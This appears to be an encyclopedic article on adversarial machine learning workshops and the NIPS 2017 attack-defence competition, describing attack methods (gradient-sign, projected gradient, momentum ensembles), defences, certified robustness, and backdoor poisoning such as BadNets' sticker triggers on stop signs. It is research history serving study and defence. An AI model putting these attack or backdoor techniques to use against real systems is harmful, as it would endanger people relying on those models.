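# Adversarial machine learning and security workshops at NIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2017 to 2021

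## Adversarial examples and the workshops held on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make learned models fail and how to build models that withstand attacks. It overlaps with wider research on robustness, which also covers failures caused by unintended changes to a model's inputs. Researchers in both areas present much of their work at three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, abbreviated NeurIPS since 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Between 2017 and 2021, these conferences hosted several one-day workshops on these failures and one large competition in which teams attacked and defended image classifiers.

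The events drew on the computer security and AI safety communities. Security researchers treat an outsider's ability to fool a model as a software vulnerability. AI safety researchers, who work to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing harm, focus more on future risks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their report on the NIPS 2017 contest, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) cite both concerns, writing that attackers could exploit today's systems and that similar weaknesses might one day let someone take control of a much more powerful AI.

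### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. The standard test case is an image classifier, a model that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Kurakin and colleagues use the term even when the model still answers correctly, which lets researchers compare a model's accuracy on adversarial examples with its accuracy on unaltered ones.

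Whether a model counts as secure depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. A spammer who uploads an image file can change every number in it, while someone who puts an object in front of a camera must account for the angle and lighting.

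Researchers usually limit how far the changed input may be from the original. An Lp ball is the set of inputs within a fixed distance, epsilon (ε), of the original, where p specifies how distance is measured. When p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. With the L-infinity distance, no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The ball is a mathematically convenient but crude substitute for "looks the same to a person". The organisers of ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) called robustness inside it a "toy" problem that remained mostly unsolved.

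The simplest attack inside an L-infinity ball is the fast gradient sign method. It needs the model's loss, J, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel value rises. The attacker moves every pixel by the full allowance, in whichever direction makes the loss go up:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

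x is the original image, y is its true label, and ∇J is the gradient with respect to the image. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the ball could raise the loss more.

Slight changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model computes the score w·x, multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, and classifies a picture as a cat whenever the score is above zero. An attacker who shifts each input by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each shift lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1. A cat picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the model no longer classifies it as a cat. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 0.03.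 The attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of the noise grows only with its square root, so photographs and other high-dimensional data are well suited to this attack.

The single-step attack often fails because real networks are not linear. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as needing little computation but having a low success rate, especially against a defender who expects it. An older attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, succeeds far more often but runs slowly, and its changes can be so small that rounding the pixel values sometimes removes them. The usual compromise is to take many small gradient steps, such as 40, and pull the image back into the ball after each one. Starting from a random point in the ball makes the attack even stronger, and this version is commonly called projected gradient descent.

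All these methods need the model's gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. Keeping a model secret is still weak protection, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. The attacker can train a model on similar data, create an adversarial example for it, and use that example against the real target. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer at between a few per cent and almost 100 per cent, depending on the models and the data. To improve the odds, an attacker can look for an example that fools several of their own models at once, or query the target and train a copy on its answers.

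### Defences, and failures that begin in the data

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Kurakin and colleagues judged it probably the most popular defence in the research of the time, but they also described its faults. The model may learn to resist only the specific attack used in training, or only the kind of change used in those examples. For example, a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel can still fail when someone makes large changes to the background. The model may also learn to mask its gradient, so that an attacker can no longer use the gradient to find adversarial examples. It still gets roughly the same inputs wrong, and examples transferred from another model still fool it.

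That last fault makes it hard to know whether a defence works, since an attack can fail because it was poor. A certified defence avoids this difficulty because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the model's answer on a given input. In the linear model above, for example, no attack with ε = 0.01 can move the score by more than 1, so a cat picture that scores 1.2 is safe and one that scores 0.6 is not. A useful limit is much harder to calculate for a deep network, where a change passes through many layers of non-linear operations. The organisers of ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* (2021) distinguished "certifiable" defences from empirical ones, whose support comes from the attacks they have survived so far.

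The call for papers for ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) separated test-time attacks, such as adversarial examples, from training-time attacks. In data poisoning, the main kind of training-time attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model fails later. A backdoor makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might classify every sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor because it uses signs without the sticker.

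Models can fail without an attacker when the data they meet in use differ from their training data, a problem called distribution shift. The organisers of the Uncertainty and Robustness workshop at ICML (2019) gave the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits that, shown a picture of a cat, may report a digit with high confidence. Both distribution shift and attacks violate the usual assumption that test data come from the same source as training data, and an attacker in effect chooses the most harmful shift. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* (2018) partly blamed that assumption for the many openings that learning algorithms, designed for benign surroundings, give an attacker.

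### What a workshop is for

A workshop is a themed event, usually one day long, attached to a larger conference. Researchers apply to organise one. In 2021 ICML asked for a two-page proposal with topics, a rough timetable, the invited speakers and any history of the event. The organisers then invite talks, call for short papers and choose which papers will be talks and which will be posters.

The workshops reviewed submissions quickly. The 2017 security workshop's *Call for Papers* limited the main text of new research papers to four pages and scheduled decisions for about two weeks after the deadline. Review took two weeks at the 2019 ICML security workshop and thirteen days at Towards Trustworthy ML. ICLR's *SafeML2019* gave reviewers four weeks but did not require them to read past the fourth page. None of the last three published formal proceedings, so authors could present unfinished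 work and usually still submit the full version to a conference or journal. Arrangements could be makeshift, and presenters at the ICML security workshop had to tape their posters to the wall.

The workshop format suits a subject that has not yet settled its terms. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security* (2017) complained that machine learning had no clear formal definition of security to match those of traditional computer security, and they wanted people from both fields to meet and work on the foundations. Three years later the ICLR workshop organisers asked for ideas "outside the box", even where a first solution performed worse than established techniques, a weakness that might well lead a main-conference reviewer to reject the paper.

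The light review makes it harder to judge what the workshops achieved. Acceptance meant that a few reviewers had read a paper briefly and found it relevant and sound, which is weak evidence that a defence works. A paper's appearance at a workshop also does not show that the workshop prompted it. The 2017 event had a separate "encore" track for work already published elsewhere, and the 2019 ICML event also took recently published papers, although the ICLR workshops of 2020 and 2021 did not.

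### The forerunner of 2016

Before 2017, security and safety shared a workshop series, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Jacob Steinhardt announced an edition at ICML in New York on 23 June in an April 2016 call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016). He sent a second call, also headed *CfP* (2016), for an edition at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. Steinhardt, then at Stanford, organised the Barcelona edition with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adrian Weller, David Duvenaud and Percy Liang. Its opening question was how to build systems that perform well on novel and even adversarial inputs.

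Steinhardt's second call divided the subject into five parts. Robustness covered hostile inputs and corrupted training data. Awareness was a system's ability to recognise when it could no longer make reliable predictions, and adaptation was its ability to cope with large changes in its surroundings. Value learning concerned how a system might learn what its users care about, and monitoring concerned how people could keep track of systems too large to check by hand. The 2017 edition, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, focused more narrowly on robustness, awareness and adaptation.

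The Barcelona workshop's sponsors came from the AI safety field. They were the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and two research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER explained in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that it supported such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give its researchers somewhere to publish. It counted all 29 of the workshop's papers as AI safety, a generous description given that the call also welcomed work on corrupted data and poorly calibrated models. The workshop's link to the later events is easier to establish, because some of the same people were involved: Steinhardt and Liang helped to organise the 2017 security workshop, and Weller helped to organise the 2019 safety workshop at ICLR.

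### The main events

From 2017 the programme split into separate workshops, sometimes held at the same time. On 8 December 2017 the competition's organisers presented its results at the conference's first competition day (NeurIPS, *NIPS 2017 Competition Track*, 2017), while the security workshop was in session. On 14 June 2019 the security and uncertainty workshops at ICML ran in different rooms (ICML workshop book, 2019), although both had called for papers on adversarial robustness.

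The organising committees overlapped a good deal. Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li and Dan Hendrycks each served on four, and all of Papernot's were for security workshops. Hendrycks worked on every edition of the uncertainty workshop, in 2019, 2020 (in ICML's *Workshops Fri* listing) and 2021 (ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*), and on ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise*, held the day after the 2021 edition. Three of the speakers in the competition's session at NeurIPS's *Competition track* (2017) became organisers in 2021: Cihang Xie at ICLR, and Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang at ICML.

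| Event | Date | Place | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (then NIPS): Adversarial Attacks and Defences competition | 4 July to 1 October 2017; results 8 December | Results in Long Beach, California | Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow, Samy Bengio |
| NeurIPS (then NIPS): Machine Learning and Computer Security | 8 December 2017 | Long Beach | Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang, Dawn Song |
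| NeurIPS: Security in Machine Learning | 7 December 2018 | Montreal | Nicolas Papernot, Jacob Steinhardt, Matt Fredrikson, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Florian Tramèr |
| ICLR: Safe Machine Learning | 6 May 2019 | New Orleans | Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Andrew Trask, Jonathan Uesato, Christina Heinze-Deml, Ray Jiang, Adrian Weller |
| ICML: Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | 14 June 2019 | Long Beach | Nicolas Papernot, Florian Tramèr, Bo Li, Dan Boneh, David Evans, Somesh Jha, Percy Liang, Patrick McDaniel, Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song |
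| ICML: Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | 14 June 2019 | Long Beach | Sharon Yixuan Li, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks, Thomas Dietterich, Justin Gilmer |
| ICLR: Towards Trustworthy ML | 26 April 2020 | Online (planned for Addis Ababa) | Nicolas Papernot, Florian Tramèr, Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini, Shibani Santurkar |
| ICML: Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | 17 July 2020 | Online | Sharon Yixuan Li, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks, Thomas Dietterich, Jasper Snoek |
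| ICLR: Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | 7 May 2021 | Online | Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein, Dawn Song |
| ICML: Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | 23 July 2021 | Online | Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks, Sharon Yixuan Li, Jasper Snoek, Silvia Chiappa, Sebastian Nowozin, Thomas Dietterich |
| ICML: A Blessing in Disguise | 24 July 2021 | Online | Francesco Croce, Yinpeng Dong, Shuo Feng, Dan Hendrycks, Zico Kolter, Bo Li, Henry Liu, Tianyu Pang, Leslie Rice, Hang Su, Tian Tian, Eric Wong |

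## The NIPS 2017 competition between attacks and defences

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran the competition because researchers had no reliable way to test defences. A defence might pass its designers' own tests only because they hadn't tried the right attack. Similarly, a new attack might have a high success rate only because the attacker had implemented the defence badly. Kurakin and colleagues considered a contest weaker evidence than a proof but much closer to real conditions than researchers' tests of their own defences, because independent teams build the attacks and want to win. They also called robustness to adversarial examples "an important part of the AI safety problem", though the contest tested only image classifiers.

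### Rules and scoring

Teams submitted programs in three tracks. A non-targeted attack had to alter images so that an unknown classifier would mislabel them. A targeted attack had to make the classifier give each image a specified label. Entries in the defence track were classifiers. Teams uploaded their code through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and the organisers ran it on their own machines.

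The organisers wanted images that nobody had tuned a model to, but that were familiar enough for teams to start from existing classifiers. They collected photographs that were not in any public dataset. They used a trained classifier to label them with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 of these images for development and could test their programs in three optional rounds. The organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

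In that round the organisers split the secret images into batches of 100 and drew ε for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. Each attack received the images and the value of ε, and had 500 seconds per batch to return altered versions. The organisers trimmed any change larger than ε, then ran every defence on every attack's images under the same time limit. With 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, this required more than 80 million classifications. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transferability.

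A defence earned a point for each altered image it labelled correctly, and its official score was its average over all attacks:

average(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

A is the set of attacks, |A| is their number, N is the number of images, xₖ is an image and yₖ is its true label. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. An attack's score was a similar average over all defences, with a point each time a defence gave an image the wrong label or, in the targeted track, the target label. A program that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count towards its opponents' scores. The published totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted.

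After the contest the organisers also calculated a worst-case score, which is a defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

worst(d) = minₐ (1/N) · Σₖ [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

### How the score decided the winner

A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. In the defence results that Kurakin and colleagues published, the two scores give very different rankings:

| Official rank | Defence | Average score | Worst-case score |
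|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Ranking the 107 defences by their worst-case results would have moved Rafael Moraes's entry from 24th place to first and reversed the relative order of the actual top four.

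The average hides a severe weakness, because a defence that got every image wrong against one of the 145 attacks would lose only 0.7 percentage points. TSAIL's defence would be the better choice if attackers picked their methods at random from the entries. But an attacker who finds a method that works can use it every time, and when each defence faced the attack that worked best against it, Moraes's entry got more than four times as many images right as TSAIL's.

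The average score also depends on which teams enter. The defence scores included the targeted attacks, which the organisers found much weaker than the non-targeted ones. Weak entries on both sides explain how the best defence averaged 95 per cent while the best non-targeted attack fooled the defences 78 per cent of the time. That attack, also TSAIL's, succeeded on only 13.6 per cent of images against the defence that resisted it best. Sangxia Huang's attack came second with almost the same average, but its worst-case score of 34.1 per cent was the highest in the track.

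Even the worst-case score probably overstates a defence's robustness, because it covers only the attacks entered in the competition. Moraes's 53.6 per cent is an upper limit on how the classifier would score against a better attacker.

### The winning attack

An ordinary iterative attack follows the gradient of one model so closely that its changes often fail on others. TSAIL reduced this problem with momentum, a standard optimisation technique that carries over part of the previous steps' direction. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave the update rule:

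gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack starts from the original image with a running total g of zero and takes T steps. At each step it calculates the gradient and divides it by the sum of its absolute values, so that one unusually large gradient cannot dominate. It then multiplies g by μ, adds the result of the division, and moves every pixel by ε/T in the direction of the new total's sign. With μ = 0, the method is the ordinary iterative attack. TSAIL's non-targeted entry used μ = 1 and ten steps, so all earlier gradients counted in full. If a pixel's gradient briefly changes sign, the total can keep the pixel moving the same way.

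Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples for one public classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on others:

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 itself | Success on Inception v4 | Success on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary iterative attack | 100.0% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Momentum attack | 100.0% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

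Momentum about doubled the iterative attack's success on the other models, but most of the examples still failed against the adversarially trained network. TSAIL therefore attacked an ensemble of eight public classifiers at once, four of them adversarially trained. The team took a weighted sum of the classifiers' logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, and followed the gradient of the combined model. A change that fools many classifiers is more likely to exploit a weakness they share, and so to fool an unknown one too.

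Targeted attacks were harder. TSAIL found that its targeted examples did not transfer, so it aimed them at several commonly used public models. The entry won, making defences give the target label 40.2 per cent of the time, probably because many defenders had built on those models. In practice, the attackers knew more about the defences than the black-box rules suggest.

### The winning defence and the runner-up

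TSAIL's defence was a neural network that cleaned each image before classification. The obvious way to train such a denoiser is to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that this removed much of the adversarial noise but that the classifier amplified what was left, layer by layer, until it again gave a wrong answer. They trained their denoiser to match the classifier's internal features instead:

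L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned version, and fₗ is the output of a layer near the top of the classifier. During training, the denoiser receives an adversarial image, predicts the noise in it and subtracts that noise. The classifier then processes both the cleaned and the original image. Training adjusts the denoiser to reduce the difference between the two sets of features and leaves the classifier unchanged.

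An undefended classifier got 41.0 per cent of images right at ε = 16, on attacks made with a model not used in training the denoiser. The pixel-trained denoiser raised this to 55.7 per cent and the feature-trained one to 71.8 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A close variant, trained to match the classifier's logits, left more pixel noise in the image than the attack had added. Liao and colleagues inferred that it worked partly by adding changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. For the contest they trained one denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the classifiers' logits.

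The runner-up, iyswim, resized each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels a side, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel square and filled the border with zeros. An image of the smallest size could go in 484 positions. The program repeated this 30 times for each image, sometimes also flipping it, and averaged the predictions. The team expected small random shifts to disrupt the precise pattern on which an adversarial example depends. They applied the method to the organisers' baseline, an adversarially trained network, and raised its average score from 77.3 to 92.4 per cent.

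### White-box attacks on the winning defences

Both defences had an advantage in the contest because attackers did not know how they worked. Liao and colleagues had also reported good results against "white-box" attacks, but the attacker in those tests knew the classifier and did not know about the denoiser in front of it. They acknowledged in a footnote that other researchers would call these attacks oblivious.

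In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018), Athalye and Carlini removed that advantage. A denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker who has it can calculate the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together. Using unmodified projected gradient descent, they cut the defended classifier's accuracy to zero and made it output any label they chose every time. They needed a change of only 4 out of 255, the smallest allowance in the contest.

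Randomisation had done no better when Athalye and Carlini tested it earlier with David Wagner in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A gradient calculated for one random resizing is a poor guide to the next, so they averaged the gradient over many resizings. Huang had used much the same idea in the contest to help attacks transfer. Attacking with the averaged gradient reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network protected only by randomisation to zero. The strongest attack tried by the defence's designers had left it at 32.8 per cent. The network lacked the adversarial training used in iyswim's contest entry.

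Whether these results matter in practice depends on how much an attacker is likely to know. Liao and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom have full access to a model, which makes black-box defence the more useful goal. Athalye and Carlini replied that even a black-box attacker may know which type of defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters, and that defences which fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box ones too. The contest results support their reply, since one entrant had already reduced TSAIL's defence to a score of 11.8 per cent without seeing it. The organisers' conclusion that practical systems might achieve "reasonable" robustness in the black-box case therefore relied heavily on the average score.

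### The contests of 2018

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) in 2018 again set independent teams' attacks against independent teams' defences, but instead of averaging across attacks, it credited a defence for an image only if the defence labelled that image correctly under every attack. This rule is stricter than the worst-case score of 2017. If one attack fools a model on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, the model's average and worst-case scores are both 50 per cent, but its CAAD score is zero. Cihang Xie, a member of the iyswim team, was also on the team that won the 2018 defence track. The winning entry, an adversarially trained network, scored 50.6 per cent against 48 attacks.

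The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018, whose organisers included Kurakin and Papernot, let attackers adapt to each defence. According to the organisers' proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), attacks could submit a limited number of inputs to a model and observe its decisions. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, gives the limit as 1,000 queries per image. The images were 64 pixels a side and belonged to 200 classes.

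The challenge also tested each entry against the current top five on the other side, so weak opponents did not inflate the scores. It measured how far an attacker had to move an image, in L2 distance, before the model failed, rather than setting a fixed ε. The winning model used the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), a variant of adversarial training, and withstood changes 11.41 per cent larger on average than the runner-up. According to *Guessing Smart*, most of the other winning models also used adversarial training, and denoisers were "notably absent".

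### RobustBench and its fixed attack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted in *RobustBench* that both NeurIPS competitions captured only the best defences entered by their deadlines. They built a public leaderboard that accepts new defences at any time. ICLR's 2021 workshop on security and safety gave the paper an honourable mention for best paper.

RobustBench replaces the opposing teams with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth searches by trial and error without using gradients, which helps expose models that mask them. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and a model counts as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail,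 much as under the CAAD rule. The first three attacks have full access to the model, which no attacker had in 2017.

A fixed test makes results comparable across years, but only for models that suit it. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that give no useful gradient, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. The rule against randomness would exclude iyswim's 2017 entry. A defence may also resist only these four attacks, whereas a rival team in a contest might try a new one. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and ranks each model by its lowest known accuracy. It flags a result as possibly unreliable when the trial-and-error attack succeeds on images where the gradient-based attacks failed.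 One flagged model's designers had reported an accuracy of 52.4 per cent. Croce and colleagues cut the model's accuracy from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent by rerunning the trial-and-error attack from more starting points.

The top of the leaderboard shows why the extra tests matter. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the leading model on RobustBench in April 2026 was 73.71 per cent accurate at ε = 8/255. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a trained network's internal features, appeared to raise the same model's accuracy to 75.28 per cent. An adaptive attack then reduced the modified version's accuracy to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original's. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, an adaptive attack cut a MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent, also below that of the model it modified.

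Scores on the leaderboard have risen, but progress has stalled. A model from an influential 2018 paper on adversarial training scores 44.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, the best from 2020 scores 65.9 per cent, and the current leader dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially robust models on four of the leaderboards and found none newer than 2024. The best ImageNet model in that study kept 62.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the allowance at which the accuracy of TSAIL's denoiser had fallen to zero. On average, the 30 ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than networks of the same design without adversarial training.

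## The security workshops and the argument over threat models

The rules of the 2017 competition specified exactly how far attackers could change an image. The organisers of the security workshop at the same conference thought attacks on real systems were much harder to define. In their *Call for Papers*, they called a science of security for machine learning "elusive", which they attributed to the lack of formal definitions, the many ways of attacking a learned model, and the difficulty of tracing where its data come from. Over the next four years, researchers at the workshops disagreed about whether small changes inside an Lp ball deserved so much study.

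### The 2017 workshop

The first of the day's four sessions covered the use of machine learning for security. Speakers described its use at the payments company Ant Financial, in spotting web addresses that malware generates automatically, and in detecting break-ins to cloud services. The next session, on cybersecurity and society, included a talk by the political scientist Allan Dafoe on "International Security and the AI Revolution". His subject was unusual for a technical workshop, but the organisers had asked for strategic analysis of present and future misuse. In the afternoon, one session covered the vulnerabilities of learned models and included a talk by Ian Goodfellow on defences, and the other covered formal definitions and verification.

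*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, won the prize for best attack paper. It describes an attack in which the attacker supplies the model. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay another company to do it or download a trained network and adapt it. A careful user tests the network on private data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, but a network with a backdoor passes this test because it misclassifies only inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. Gu and colleagues made such networks by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger and a wrong label to each copy, and including the copies in the training set.

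For handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on unaltered images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of images with the trigger. For American traffic signs, they used a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the networks classified between 90 and 94 per cent of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

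A backdoor could also survive retraining. A backdoored network adapted to Swedish signs using clean data got 74.9 per cent of unmarked signs right but only 61.6 per cent of signs marked with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. By amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger before releasing the network, an attacker could reduce accuracy on marked signs to 45.1 per cent, though accuracy on unmarked signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent. However, the simulated user retrained only the final layers, a common shortcut that left the trigger-detecting layers unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of retraining the whole network.

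Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because a network is supposed to recognise particular features and respond to them.

### A proof that covers every attack in the ball

The prize for best defence paper went to a certified defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, considered every set of final scores that an attacker could produce from an image x:

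Z(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

f is the network and Δ is the attacker's change. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in this set, no attack in the ball can succeed. But the set has an irregular, non-convex shape, and searching it exactly takes too long for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger convex set that is easier to search. If the correct label wins everywhere in the larger set, it also wins everywhere in the smaller one.

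The irregular shape comes from the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit's input v must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its true output is z = max(0, v), a line with a bend in it. Wong and Kolter allowed any output in the triangle around that line:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, an input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.5. The method may therefore fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

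The remaining task is to find the point in the larger set where the correct label's lead over each wrong label is smallest. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but solving one for every image and label would be too slow. Wong and Kolter used a related problem, the dual, in which any valid solution gives a guaranteed lower limit on the lead. Once they had the limits l and u for each unit, they could calculate a good solution in a single backward pass through a modified version of the network. That made the guarantee fast enough to compute during training, so they trained the network to improve its worst case.

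The version published at ICML 2018 gives these error rates for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered images | 1.07% | 1.80% |
| Error under projected gradient descent | 81.68% | 4.11% |
| Proven upper limit on error under any attack in the ball | 100% | 5.82% |

The certified network's true worst-case error on these test images must lie between 4.11 and 5.82 per cent. The competition's worst-case scores gave only one end of such a range.

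Certified training took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation, and was not feasible for photographs of ImageNet size. On a harder set of small clothing images, it raised the error on unaltered images from 9.36 to 21.73 per cent. Wong and Kolter themselves wanted researchers to look beyond norm limits, since other groups had fooled networks with specially made glasses and simple rotations.

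The workshop also included a demonstration of an attack that worked on physical objects. An ordinary adversarial image often stops working when the camera moves, so Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised over many views at once:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x′ is the altered surface pattern, t is a randomly chosen view, and E is the average over views. The first term rewards confidence in the target label, and the second penalises visible differences d, weighted by λ. The simulated views varied in distance, angle, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. The researchers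 had full access to the classifier, so the results show that physical attacks are possible, but not that an outsider could easily make one.

### Wider themes in 2018 and 2019

The organisers of the 2018 NeurIPS security workshop complained that most research covered only a few applications and threat models. They wanted invited speakers to address accountability and the social side of misuse. The technology scholar danah boyd gave a keynote, *A Sociotechnical Approach to Security in Machine Learning* (2018). Another talk was on *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018).

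The workshop added privacy to its title at ICML in 2019. The call for papers covered model stealing and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any one person's data. One poster, by Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, covered poisoned data that gets past the filters meant to remove it. The organisers still hoped for consensus on a rigorous framework for describing attacks, but such a framework would have to cover problems as varied as those in the papers.

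Adam Gleave and colleagues' poster on adversarial policies is a good example of a threat model that an Lp ball does not describe. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and in reinforcement learning the agent improves it by trial and error. Gleave's attacker controls another agent in the victim's environment and trains it to behave in ways that make the victim fail. The attacker cannot edit what the victim sees, but can do anything the environment allows.

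### The case against small perturbations

The most detailed criticism of the Lp ball came from a group that included Goodfellow, one of the competition's organisers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance. They compared those rules with what attackers might plausibly want to do:

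| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks or sounds normal | An advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
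| Any input at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

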